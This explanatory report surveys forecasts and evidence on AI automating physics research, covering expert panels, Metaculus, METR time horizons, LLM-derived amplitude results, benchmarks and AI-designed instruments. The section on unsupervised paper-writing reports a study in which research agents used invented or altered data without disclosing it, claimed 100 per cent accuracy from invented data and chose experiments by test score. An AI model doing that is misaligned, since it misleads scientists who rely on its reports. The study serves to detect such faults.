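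Murphy and colleagues described three scenarios for 2030, including a "rapid" one in which AI matches or surpasses the best human abilities in most domains. The average expert predicted that 23 per cent of panellists would choose the rapid scenario in 2030. Murphy and colleagues first reported this figure, one of the panel's most quoted, as the chance that the average expert gave the scenario. The institute corrected the statement after a reader objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the project. An expert who was certain that the panel would split 23 to 77 could give the same answer while seeing no chance of a majority for rapid progress.

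### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts, which it combines into a single estimate. It has two well-known questions on general AI. On 26 July 2026, the estimates in its list of AGI questions were August 2028 for the easier one, on "weakly general AI", and October 2032 for the harder one, on the "first general AI system". The estimate for the harder question was April 2033 in February, according to a copy on Longterm Wiki.

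The easier question requires a system that can complete three narrow tasks and pass a kind of Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person in conversation. The harder one requires the system to pass a two-hour test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, according to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold. Metaculus's wording has also included a robotics condition, under which the system must assemble a scale model of a car from written instructions.

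If the robot condition still applies, it could explain none, some or all of the gap of just over four years, because the question resolves only once a system has met every condition. Removing the robot condition would hardly change the date if forecasters expect the long conversation test to be passed last, but it would eliminate the gap if they expect AI to meet all the other conditions by 2028. Metaculus would need a separate forecast for each condition to tell these cases apart.

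Even on the second assumption, the gap is a forecast about assembling a kit, for which someone has already designed the parts, made them to fit and written the instructions. The NIST group had to decide what its control system should do and find out why the pendulum was twisting when it shouldn't, without instructions for either.

Manifold's version uses the same criteria but has stood at 2036. It reports an average date, which a few forecasts far in the future can pull well past the middle of the range. It also had few participants, while almost 2,000 people had made forecasts on Metaculus.

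### How much the definition matters

None of these questions is about when machines will design, build and run a physics experiment. The closest ones differ in what machines must achieve and in how much physical work that involves.

| Exercise | What AI must be able to do | Physical work | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, easier question | Hold a conversation and do three narrow tasks | No | August 2028 |
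| Metaculus, harder question | Pass a longer conversation test and other tests | Assembling a model car, if the condition still applies | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | All | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Outperform professionals at most non-physical work | None | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Do every occupation | All | 2098 |

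Definitions don't fully explain why the dates differ. AI Impacts asked about every task, including physical ones, yet its respondents gave a date eight years earlier than LEAP's experts gave for non-physical work alone. Part of the reason may be that LEAP requires a commercial product and the agreement of most of the panel. The two groups also consist of different people, and AI researchers may be more optimistic about their field than economists and policy researchers are. However, Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the professions on their panel.

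Asking the same people about several thresholds shows more clearly how definitions affect forecasts. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) did this with people attending three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent expected an even chance that AI could do 90 per cent of the tasks people are paid for by 2043, and 99 per cent by 2068. Raising the threshold by nine percentage points doubled the wait from 25 years to 50. The study does not show which tasks respondents had in mind for the last 10 per cent. If these included awkward manual jobs, such as repairing a one-off instrument, experimental physics would fall near the later date.

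Under a vaguer definition of AGI, some researchers say it already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on a Romanian technology site, reports an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a broad range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22 per cent of respondents said AGI already existed, and another 24 per cent expected it within two years. The sample is small, and respondents could have interpreted "a broad range" very differently, but the definition clearly does not require a system to handle equipment.

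### Extrapolating from METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress directly. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, give the same tasks to an AI model and fit a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the curve falls to a chosen success rate, usually 50 per cent. At that rate, a two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

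OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that March and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable because its current task set contains too few long tasks. At a success rate of 80 per cent, Mythos Preview's horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes.

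The estimated growth rate depends on the starting year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. METR's earlier estimate, which went back to 2019, was about seven months.

These figures can be extrapolated to a project that would take a skilled person a month, or 168 hours if the month has 21 working days of eight hours. The horizon would have to double about 3.4 times to grow from 16 hours to 168. At 131 days per doubling, that would take 444 days, from March 2026 to June 2027. For 80 per cent success, the horizon would have to double almost 5.8 times from its starting point of 3.1 hours.

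| Doubling time | Month-long tasks at 50% success | Month-long tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | August 2027 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| 7 months | March 2028 | July 2029 |

All six dates assume that the trend continues at a constant rate and that the 80 per cent horizon grows as fast as the 50 per cent one. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post, predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It attributes part of the recent speed to companies' increased spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Once that training uses a large share of their computing budgets, companies cannot keep increasing the share so quickly. However, 16 hours was a minimum, so the dates for 50 per cent success could be too late.

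LEAP's experts expected a much sharper slowdown. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an even chance that AI would manage eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2030. The best horizon at that success rate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and if it doubled every 131 days, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. The median expert predicted a horizon of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview while the survey was still running. That suggests the experts were too cautious about software, at least in the short run.

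METR's results are much weaker evidence about work with apparatus, because its tasks are mostly software. An agent writing a program can run it, read the error message and try again within seconds, and it can restore the previous version if it breaks something. An experimenter who drops a test mass or contaminates a vacuum chamber can't undo the mistake that way. A 50 per cent success rate is also more useful in software, where automatic tests can often catch failures before they do harm.

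Software agents can usually find what they need in the files they are given. At NIST, nothing in the control program would have revealed the gas effect that twisted the pendulum. Someone had to suspect the gas and then change the conditions in the chamber to see whether the twist changed too. An agent might suggest that gas was the cause, but testing this takes sensors in the right places and a way to alter the equipment.

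Human working time is also a weaker guide to difficulty in a laboratory than in programming. Longer programs are usually harder to write because the time is mostly spent thinking and typing. A month of measurements may involve one difficult afternoon and four weeks of the instrument repeating the same measurement, while a ten-minute repair may depend on years of practice. A model's time horizon in software therefore can't be converted into the length of experiment it could carry out.

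The extrapolation is more relevant to the parts of physics that people already do at a computer, such as simulating a design, writing control software and analysing data. But even there, forecasters tend to focus on programming itself. For example, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the original AI Futures Model used METR's measurements to predict an "Automated Coder", defined as an AI that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using for coding. To measure a comparable horizon for experiments, researchers would have to time skilled physicists working on faults in real instruments, then test a machine on the same faults.

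## How much research can AI already do on a computer, without a laboratory?

Theoretical and computational physics should be the easiest parts of the field to automate, because an agent can do the work with text and code alone. Kaplan gave a 50% chance that AI would mostly replace theorists by some point between January 2028 and January 2029. By the autumn of 2026, language models had produced new results in scattering amplitudes, but in two prominent cases physicists had already done much of the work leading to the answer.

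### A formula for gluons

Gluons carry the strong force, which binds quarks inside protons and neutrons. To find the amplitude for a gluon collision, physicists add up Feynman diagrams, each representing one way the collision could happen. The number of diagrams grows faster than exponentially with the number of gluons, but their sum sometimes simplifies to a very short expression. In 1986, Parke and Taylor published a one-term formula for amplitudes in which two gluons have negative helicity and the rest have positive. Helicity describes whether a particle's spin points along its direction of motion or against it.

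Theorists often assumed that when only one gluon has negative helicity, the amplitude is zero at "tree level", which includes only diagrams without closed loops. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception.

The usual argument that the amplitude is zero starts by describing each gluon with a polarisation vector, which theorists have some freedom to choose. With one negative gluon, they can make all the vectors perpendicular to each other, so the product of any two is zero. The amplitude can then be nonzero only if every vector is multiplied by a momentum. But a tree diagram with n gluons has at most n − 2 momenta to multiply the n vectors, so the amplitude is zero. The argument fails when the gluons are "half-collinear", a special kind of alignment, because this choice would make some of the vectors infinite.

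These half-collinear configurations exist only when the momenta are complex numbers, or in a mathematical space with two dimensions of time and two of space, so a collider could not test the result.

The physicists derived a recursion rule, which builds the amplitude for many gluons out of those for fewer, and used it to work out the cases from three gluons to six. The six-gluon expression had 32 terms. They then looked at a special case in which one incoming negative gluon decays into n − 1 positive ones, where the long expressions shrink to short products. GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, conjectured a formula for any number of gluons:

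A = ½(s₂ + t₂) × ½(s₃ + t₃) × … × ½(sₙ₋₁ + tₙ₋₁)

Each s and t is either +1 or −1. The value of sₘ depends on the momenta of gluons m and m + 1, and tₘ depends on the momentum of gluon 1 and the combined momentum of gluons 2 to m. If sₘ and tₘ have opposite signs for any m, the amplitude is zero. Otherwise it is +1 or −1.

According to NDTV's *ChatGPT Spends 12 Hours Reasoning To Derive New Physics Formula*, the physicists had worked out the small cases by hand but failed to simplify them. The simplification was probably the harder step, because once someone has written those cases as products, the next factor is fairly easy to guess. The paper does not specify how much of the simplification the model did. It credits AI only with the formula and its proof, so the question and the recursion rule were presumably the physicists' work.

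A different model, which Guevara and colleagues call "a new internal OpenAI model", produced the proof. NDTV describes it as a version of GPT-5.2 with extra scaffolding and reports that it reasoned for about 12 hours. The proof shows that nearly all the terms in the recursion vanish in the special case, leaving a single term that can be rewritten as the conjectured product. The physicists checked the solution by hand against the standard recursion. They also confirmed that the formula has properties every such amplitude must have. For example, as the energy of one gluon approaches zero, the formula for n gluons has to turn into the one for n − 1. Readers can therefore accept the result without trusting the model, but they can't judge how much steering the models needed, because the paper does not include the prompts or record failed attempts.

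Nathaniel Craig, a physicist at the University of California, called the paper "clearly journal-level research" and said he was already thinking about what it meant for his own group's work, according to NDTV. Guevara and colleagues were more restrained, writing that the role of these amplitudes in the theory "remains to be understood" and that a simpler formula may exist. They hope the result will resolve a puzzle about self-dual Yang–Mills theory, a restricted version of the theory of gluons. Its classical equations have a rich set of solutions, but theorists had thought almost all its tree amplitudes were zero, even though the solutions and amplitudes should contain the same information.

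Other physicists have since cited the result. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) derives the usual zero for ordinary configurations and notes the half-collinear exception. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) extends the argument to gravitons, the hypothetical carriers of gravity. Two of the five people credited on the gluon paper are at OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), so the company had a stake in how the work was presented.

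The model's contribution was at level 1, or perhaps level 2, on King's scale. It solved a hard step in a project that people had set up, which is well short of writing papers "pretty autonomously".

### Nine loops from one prompt

A second result needed less supervision. Matt von Hippel, who writes the blog 4gravitons, used to calculate amplitudes in a simpler theory related to the theory of gluons. In August 2026 he challenged AI companies to solve an open problem in that field on a budget an ordinary academic could afford. Anthropic chose the six-particle amplitude at nine loops, one more than people had reached. Each loop adds a finer quantum correction and makes the calculation much harder.

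Claude worked on a nine-loop physics problem for several days from a single prompt, with almost no human intervention, according to 新智元's *Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题* (2026), a Chinese news report. One part of its answer has 30 billion terms when written out. Lance Dixon, the physicist who checked the result, said that most theorists around him already accepted that language models would upend physics but did not know when it would happen to them, and that for him it happened on 1 September.

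Von Hippel was less surprised. He explains in *It Got to My Field* (4gravitons, 2026) that the problem had a clear recipe, which physicists had refined over several papers. He had expected the recipe to need too much computing power to work without a new technique, but it didn't. Another group obtained most of the same result at about the same time with much less help from AI. He concludes that we can learn a lot from the episode about what a theorist with $1,000 to spare can now do, but little about whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs.

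That price is his estimate, while 新智元 reports several thousand dollars. He attributes at least 90 per cent of the computing cost to the language model, so a person writing the code would have used perhaps a tenth of the computing power. Anthropic paid him to write a guest post about the result, and he has not seen the model's logs. But he signed no agreement with the company, and it used a model that outsiders can also use, so other physicists can soon check whether the claim was exaggerated.

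This is stronger evidence of independence than the gluon paper, because Claude apparently completed a long calculation without a physicist guiding it. It is weaker evidence of originality, because people had written the method. Models can also help improve such methods. Wehlen (2026), in *AI agents act as search tool for more efficient collider physics calculations*, reports that algorithms proposed by language models have made amplitude calculations more efficient.

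### Tests on recent physics papers

A benchmark shows how often different models fail on the same set of problems, whereas companies choose which successes to announce. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) built *PRL-BENCH* from 100 papers that Physical Review Letters, a leading physics journal, published between August 2025 and March 2026. With more than ten specialists, they turned each paper into a project with a motivation, a precise goal and several subtasks, without telling the model which method to use.

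The models could run code but could not search the web, where they might have found the original papers. Each model attempted every project five times. GPT-5 graded the final answers and intermediate steps using a scheme set in advance. The scores are out of 100.

| Model | Overall | High-energy physics | Statistical physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.3 | 47.5 | 40.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 40.1 | 37.2 | 25.9 |
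| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 37.8 | 35.6 | 24.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.4 | 40.5 | 32.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.4 | 31.0 | 33.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.9 | 31.8 | 25.7 |

The marks include partial credit, so a score of 44 does not mean that Gemini reproduced 44 of the 100 papers. The models date from early 2026, and companies have since released stronger ones, so the scores are better read as a baseline than a limit.

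For most of the AI models, about half the errors came from choosing the wrong physical model or formula. Calculation errors accounted for roughly 20 to 30 per cent, and faulty derivations for about 10 per cent. But incomplete or unsupported answers made up 64 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's failures. Zhang and colleagues report that it repeatedly restarted derivations and added unjustified assumptions to keep them consistent.

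This pattern may explain why the nine-loop calculation worked. A method refined over several papers removes the decision that models most often got wrong on the benchmark, leaving a long calculation to carry out carefully. If so, AI will take over the parts of theory that have established methods well before the parts where a physicist must first decide which approximation applies.

PRL-Bench is also limited to projects with a goal that someone else chose and an answer that a judge can check. Zhang and colleagues excluded papers that were mainly experimental or that needed large datasets, heavy computing or specialised simulation software. A high score would therefore be little evidence that AI can simulate a detector, for instance, although that work is also done on a computer.

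### Papers written without supervision

Some systems, such as The AI Scientist, produce whole papers with little or no human help. Agent Laboratory does similar work but lets the user give feedback at any stage. Reviewers for two AI conferences accepted several machine-generated papers in 2025, most of them for workshops, though the amount of human involvement varied.

A paper can pass review even if it used flawed methods. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist for four faults. Both systems do machine-learning research, in which a program learns from one set of examples and is then scored on a separate test set. The researchers invented a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes so that it could not have been in the language models' training data.

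To see whether the systems would pick easy datasets, the researchers first asked them to choose four from a set of 20 that ranged from very easy to very hard. To find out whether the systems looked at the test answers, the researchers secretly made 20 or 30 per cent of those answers wrong, so that a score well above 80 or 70 per cent, respectively, would be suspicious. They then supplied two equally valid measures of accuracy and arranged for one to look worse, so the systems could report only the better one.

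The last test examined how a system chooses which of its experiments to write up. Researchers are supposed to choose a method without looking at its test score, because the best score among many methods may be due to luck. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments, then reversed the test scores so that the experiment that did best on the other measures had the worst test score. If a system ignored test scores, as it should, its choice would not change.

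| Fault tested | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy datasets | No preference for easy ones, but 82% of selections were the first four on the list | 47% of choices were easy when the system saw earlier record scores, 18% when it did not |
| Peeking at test answers | None; used partial or invented data in 2 of 20 runs | None; used partial or invented data in 5 of 20 runs |
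| Reporting only the flattering measure | No sign of intent, but the choice depended on which measure came first in the instructions | No sign of intent, but 16 of 40 runs used neither of the requested measures |
| Selecting by test score | Chose the best experiment 78.5% of the time before the reversal and 43.5% after | Chose the best experiment 82% of the time before the reversal and 31.5% after |

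Using invented data, three runs of The AI Scientist reported 100 per cent accuracy on a task where the wrong answers should have limited accuracy to about 70 or 80 per cent. Agent Laboratory did not disclose in its papers that it had changed the data, and The AI Scientist sometimes left this out too. Without that disclosure, a reader would have assumed the scores came from the original data.

The most consistent fault was choosing experiments by their test scores. The AI Scientist never picked the worst experiment before the reversal, but picked it 49 per cent of the time afterwards. A physicist who tried many analyses and published the one with the most pleasing answer would be making the same mistake, which the sealed envelope at NIST was meant to prevent. Developers could fix much of this by hiding the test scores until the system has made its choice. The study tested only two systems,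 using models from 2025, so these frequencies may not apply to newer ones.

Checking AI's research remains a problem. When Luo and colleagues asked a language model to spot the four faults, it was right 51 per cent of the time from the finished paper alone, no better than chance, and 74 per cent of the time when it also had the logs and code. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a research system that saves a detailed record of its work for separate "audit agents" to question. Scientists working with those agents found 14 times as many valid errors as scientists checking by hand. AI can therefore make its own output easier to check, provided that developers keep the records and scientists still judge what the audit agents find.

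Newer models have not removed the need for that judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. This is a small sample, and the authors may have judged answers that differed from their own too harshly. Still, the agents failed in machine learning, where the experiments are programs and which their developers know better than any other field.

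### Whether agents are built for discovery

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that such failures come from how developers train and use language models, so larger models and better tools will not fix them. They accept that AI is already useful as a "co-scientist", doing some of the work while people do other parts, such as choosing the problem or interpreting the results.

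They first argue that AI draws researchers towards problems with plenty of data and a number to optimise, because it works best on those. They cite Hao and colleagues' study of 41.3 million papers, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while AI adoption narrowed the range of topics studied by 4.6 per cent.

They also argue that models learn too little from published papers. Papers rarely record practical knowledge, such as which recipes need undocumented adjustments, and they leave out most failures. A language model trained only on successes may never learn when to abandon an idea. In a 2016 experiment, a machine-learning model trained on unpublished failed syntheses was better than experienced chemists at predicting the right conditions for making new compounds.

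Companies train models to give answers people prefer, which may also push every model towards the same conventional ideas. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 models from four providers to suggest new hypotheses based on 102 papers in materials science and biology. On the materials papers, suggestions from different providers scored 0.64 for similarity, where 1 means identical, while repeated suggestions from one model scored 0.72. Asking ten models instead of one model ten times raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6.

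This shows that consulting several models adds little variety. Preference training may not be the cause, since the models were also trained on much of the same literature. Ten scientists given the same paper might not come up with more varied ideas either.

Ríos-García and colleagues, cited by Bisht and colleagues, provide more direct evidence. They examined more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields and found that agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of them. When evidence contradicted a belief, agents revised it in only 26 per cent of cases. The underlying language model explained far more of the variation in success than the tools and routines around it. This suggests that improving those tools and routines won't help much, but better models might.

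Bisht and colleagues respond to the objection that human scientists are also biased and often wrong. They argue that science corrects individuals through criticism and replication, whereas a second AI system is likely to share the errors of the first. They also respond to those who cite AlphaFold, the program that predicts protein structures, by arguing that people had stated its problem decades earlier and defined what would count as success.

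Others see this human supervision as temporary. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) agrees that current systems work under human direction but sees them as an important step towards autonomous research. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), a paper on cosmology, treats autonomous discovery as an optimisation problem in which an agent chooses the sequence of actions with the highest expected value. Bisht and colleagues doubt that a single fixed measure of value can work, because a surprising result often changes what a scientist is trying to achieve. The cosmology paper allows the measure to include broader goals, such as finding unexpected patterns, but someone would still have to decide how much each goal counts.

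They concentrate on sciences where a test may take months, and do not dispute claims of autonomy in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof in seconds. This exception is important for theoretical physics. The amplitude calculations resemble mathematics because physicists could check them against known rules without an experiment. The argument therefore counts much less against Kaplan's forecast for theorists who do such calculations than against any forecast for experimentalists. Theorists who propose explanations for dark matter fall in between, since a computer can check their algebra but only observation can show whether they are right.

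Bisht and colleagues also don't claim that autonomous AI scientists are impossible. They recommend training models against physical simulations, giving agents a lasting record of what they believe and how strongly, and registering AI-generated hypotheses before testing them. Developers could try all of these within a few years, so the paper is a stronger argument against forecasts that simply extend current trends than against any particular date.

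### The dispute over new concepts

Even a system that solved every problem it was given might never invent a theory like relativity. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) divides discoveries in physics into three rough categories. The first is new solutions, predictions and devices, such as the transistor. The second is new equations and laws, such as Kepler's laws of planetary motion. The third is new principles or mathematical frameworks, such as calculus and general relativity. The paper lists AI discoveries in the first two categories, including formulas for scattering amplitudes found by language models, but none in the third.

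Shalyt and colleagues think that novel ideas are easy to come up with and that the hard part is judging which are worth years of effort. They do not think AI lacks creativity, since the program AlphaGo played a move in 2016 that overturned expert intuition about the game of Go, and AI models have more recently disproved well-known mathematical conjectures in unexpected ways. Einstein, for example, developed general relativity from abstract principles about symmetry rather than from data on Mercury's orbit, and kept at it for about a decade. Physicists rarely write down how they make such judgements, so models have little to learn from. Training also pulls models towards the consensus, which a revolutionary idea contradicts by definition.

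They also see a wider trend. Early programs such as BACON looked for explicit equations, while many recent successes, including AlphaFold, predict accurately without offering a theory that people can understand. The gluon formula is an exception because it is short and explicit. The nine-loop answer is also explicit, but it has 30 billion terms, so people can't learn much from reading it. *EurekaBench* (2026) similarly distinguishes finding a correct solution from gaining an insight that explains related phenomena and suggests new research.

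Shalyt and colleagues want AI to produce explicit theories, because physicists can test a theory and find out where it fails, whereas they can only retrain a black box. They acknowledge that an AI system might develop mathematics it could not explain to people, in which case insisting on explanations would slow it down. They also acknowledge that some parts of nature may have no simple theory, so accurate prediction would be the best anyone can do.

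The absence of Category C discoveries matters less for Kaplan's forecast than for Schwartz and Ginsberg's prediction that AI may learn to ask good questions within a decade. Very few physicists ever make a Category C discovery. Shalyt and colleagues put even the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, in Category B. AI could therefore do most of what theorists are paid for without inventing a new framework.

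Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test for the missing ability called the "1911 cutoff" test. Researchers would train a model without any knowledge of general relativity, give it the observations available before Einstein's theory, and see whether it arrived at similar principles. They would have to remove every trace of the theory from the training data, or the model might only be remembering it. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that if AI passed such tests but still produced no comparable new theory, the obstacle might lie partly in physics, because the remaining theories may be too complex to find or impossible to test by experiment.

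## Can AI design experiments and instruments?

Physicists do much of their instrument design at a computer, choosing the parts of an apparatus, their arrangement and their settings so that it measures what is wanted. AI can therefore take part without handling any equipment. An international team reviewed AI's record at this in *Nature* in September 2026. *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments*, a University of Vienna news article about the review, reports that in several areas of physics AI can propose experiments that give more precise results than human designs.

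Techno-Science, a science-news site, reports that AI has produced designs for quantum optics experiments, particle detectors, neutrino antennas and gravitational-wave detectors, and that laboratories have built some of them. AI's record is best in quantum optics, where physicists can assemble a new layout on a table from parts they already own. For gravitational-wave and particle detectors, most of the evidence comes from simulations.

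### How a program searches for a design

People specify what the instrument should achieve, which parts the program may use, and limits such as a maximum laser power. The program generates a design, and a simulator calculates a score for how well it would work. Another program, the optimiser, uses the scores to select the next changes. The cycle can repeat thousands of times before anyone builds anything.

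Engineers have long used optimisers to adjust the settings of an existing design, such as the reflectivity of its mirrors. More ambitious programs also choose which parts to include, where to put them and how to connect them.

The number of possible layouts grows very quickly with the number of positions in an instrument. An instrument with ten positions, each holding one of five kinds of component, has 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, possible layouts. At one minute per simulation, a single computer would take more than 18 years to try them all. If each component also had just ten possible settings, there would be 10¹⁰ versions of every layout and about 10¹⁷ designs in total.

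An optimiser can search much faster if it can calculate which small changes would improve the score. This is straightforward for laser power, which can go up or down slightly. It is harder for a layout, because a program can't add a fraction of a mirror.

Programmers get round this by putting an adjustable part in every position. Suppose each position holds a mirror whose transmission, t, can take any value from 0 to 1. At t = 1 all the light passes through, as if the mirror were not there, and at t = 0 the mirror reflects everything. Let L be a score for which lower is better. The program calculates the slope ∂L/∂t, which is how fast L changes as t changes, and then updates the setting:

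new t = old t − η × ∂L/∂t

Here η sets the size of the step. The program updates all the settings together and repeats this until no small change helps. Since t can end up at either extreme, this "gradient" method can add or remove mirrors without trying every layout separately.

Gradient methods can get stuck on a design that no small change improves, even when a very different design would be much better. Programs therefore start from many random designs and keep the best results.

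### Quantum experiments that laboratories have built

Mario Krenn, now a professor at the University of Tübingen, began automating the design of experiments when he was a student in Vienna. His group could not find an arrangement of optical parts to produce the quantum effects it wanted. He described the parts mathematically, spent a few hours writing a search program and left it running. According to the University of Vienna, the program had produced a proposed solution by the next day.

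*Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015) describes MELVIN, a program for designing experiments that create unusual kinds of entanglement. Entanglement is a link between particles that makes measurements on them agree more closely than classical physics allows. Most experiments entangle particles that each have two possible states, but Krenn's group in Vienna wanted to entangle three particles with three or more states each.

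MELVIN placed beam splitters, mirrors, prisms, holograms and sorting devices at random in six light paths, which allowed about 10¹⁵ configurations. It calculated the quantum state each arrangement would produce, checked it against the group's criteria, and simplified and reported the arrangements that passed. In about 150 hours on a laptop, it found 51 experiments, each producing a different kind of entanglement. One was the first practical design for a three-state version of the Greenberger–Horne–Zeilinger state, a form of three-particle entanglement, so there was no human design to compare it with.

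MELVIN could also store a successful arrangement and reuse it as a single part. The group tested this on operations that move a photon through a cycle of states. MELVIN took three and a half hours on average to find an eight-step cycle when it could use stored arrangements, but found none in 250 hours without them.

The group was already building several of the designs when it published. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) reports that MELVIN had led to a dozen new experiments in laboratories around the world. These results are strong evidence that a program can find useful experiments that experts have missed. But people chose the target states, and they still had to align the parts and take the measurements.

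MELVIN's successor, THESEUS, uses gradients instead of random search. It represents an experiment as a graph, in which lines with adjustable weights connect the photon paths. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Quantum Technologies* (2022) explains that this turns an unlimited choice of layouts into a finite set of continuous variables. If a weight falls to zero, its connection disappears from the design.

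### New layouts for gravitational-wave detectors

Gravitational waves are ripples in spacetime, produced by events such as black hole collisions. The LIGO observatories in the United States detect them by sending laser light down two perpendicular four-kilometre arms and comparing the light that returns. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) searched for detector layouts that could detect weaker waves.

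Researchers built a virtual grid of cells, each containing a beam splitter or a device that routes light according to its direction of travel, surrounded by four adjustable mirrors. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable parameters, including laser powers, mirror masses and distances. Some settings reproduce LIGO Voyager, a proposed upgrade to the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors, while others produce layouts that nobody has tried.

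The optimiser, called Urania, ran 1,000 gradient searches in parallel and removed parts that made no difference to the result. The whole project used about 1.5 million processor-hours. Long periods with almost no improvement ended in sudden jumps when a search found a new way of arranging the light.

For the baseline, the team optimised more than 50 of Voyager's settings separately for each range of frequencies. This made the baseline harder to beat, but it means that any gain over it must come from a better layout. The table gives the largest improvement in sensitivity the team found for each target.

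| Target | Frequencies | Gain over optimised Voyager | Gain over original Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose detector | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 times | 6.8 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 times | 9.5 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 times | 5.0 times |
| Merging neutron stars | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 times | 9.0 times |

The average gain in sensitivity across a range can be much smaller than the largest gain. For supernovae, the average gain was a factor of 1.6. Even a modest gain matters, because a detector that is 1.6 times as sensitive can detect the same event 1.6 times as far away, and the volume of space it covers grows with the cube of that distance. The team estimates that the detector would observe 3.8 times as many supernovae.

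All these results come from simulation. The team put every layout that beat the baseline into a public "zoo", which has 50 layouts according to some parts of the paper and 59 according to others. The team argues that most of these layouts would not need extreme changes to LIGO's existing sites.

Rana Adhikari, a LIGO physicist who worked on the search, had a more modest estimate for the real observatory. He told Quanta Magazine that LIGO would have been 10 or 15 per cent more sensitive all along if its builders had had the AI's insights. By the same cube rule, it would have made roughly 33 to 52 per cent more detections. Aephraim Steinberg, a quantum-optics specialist at the University of Toronto, was impressed that the program had found anything new after thousands of people had worked on LIGO for 40 years.

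### Antennas and particle detectors

Evolutionary searches imitate natural selection. A program scores a population of designs, combines and alters the best ones, then scores the resulting designs. *Using Evolutionary Algorithms to Design Antennas with Greater Sensitivity* (2021) uses this method to design antennas that detect radio signals from very energetic neutrinos, particles that rarely interact with matter.

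The program optimized antennas for sensitivity to neutrinos in a simulation, and by that measure the evolved antennas outperformed those that experiments were already using. However, every design was a "bicone", a familiar kind of antenna made of two cones, and the program adjusted only six numbers that described its shape. Urania, by contrast, could change the whole arrangement of a detector.

Particle detectors are harder to optimise because their many layers affect one another. Adding material to an inner layer may improve its own measurements but disturb particles before they reach the next layer. *Progress in End-to-End Optimization of Detectors for Fundamental Physics with Differentiable Programming* (2023) points out that optimising each part separately therefore gives a different result from optimising the whole detector. Teams usually tune the software after they have settled the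 hardware, but *On the Codesign of Scientific Experiments and Industrial Systems* (2026) recommends optimising both together, since a cheaper sensor may be good enough if better software analyses its signals.

*Large Language Models for Physics Instrument Design* (Zoccheddu, Qasim and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of machine learning in instrument design to 2017, when physicists optimised a shield against unwanted muons for SHiP, an experiment planned at CERN. They used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the designs already simulated and uses it to choose the next one. This found good designs with relatively few simulations. A later group trained a neural network to imitate the simulator and, unlike the simulator, the network could supply the slopes that a gradient search needs.

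### Language models as detector designers

Zoccheddu and colleagues compared language models with reinforcement learning on two simplified design problems. One was where to put the sensor layers in a calorimeter, which measures particles' energy, and the other was where to put tracking stations around a magnet. A budget limited the sensors in both. The language models received the rules and the best designs so far, then proposed complete new designs. The same simulator scored the designs from both methods, and reinforcement learning produced better final ones.

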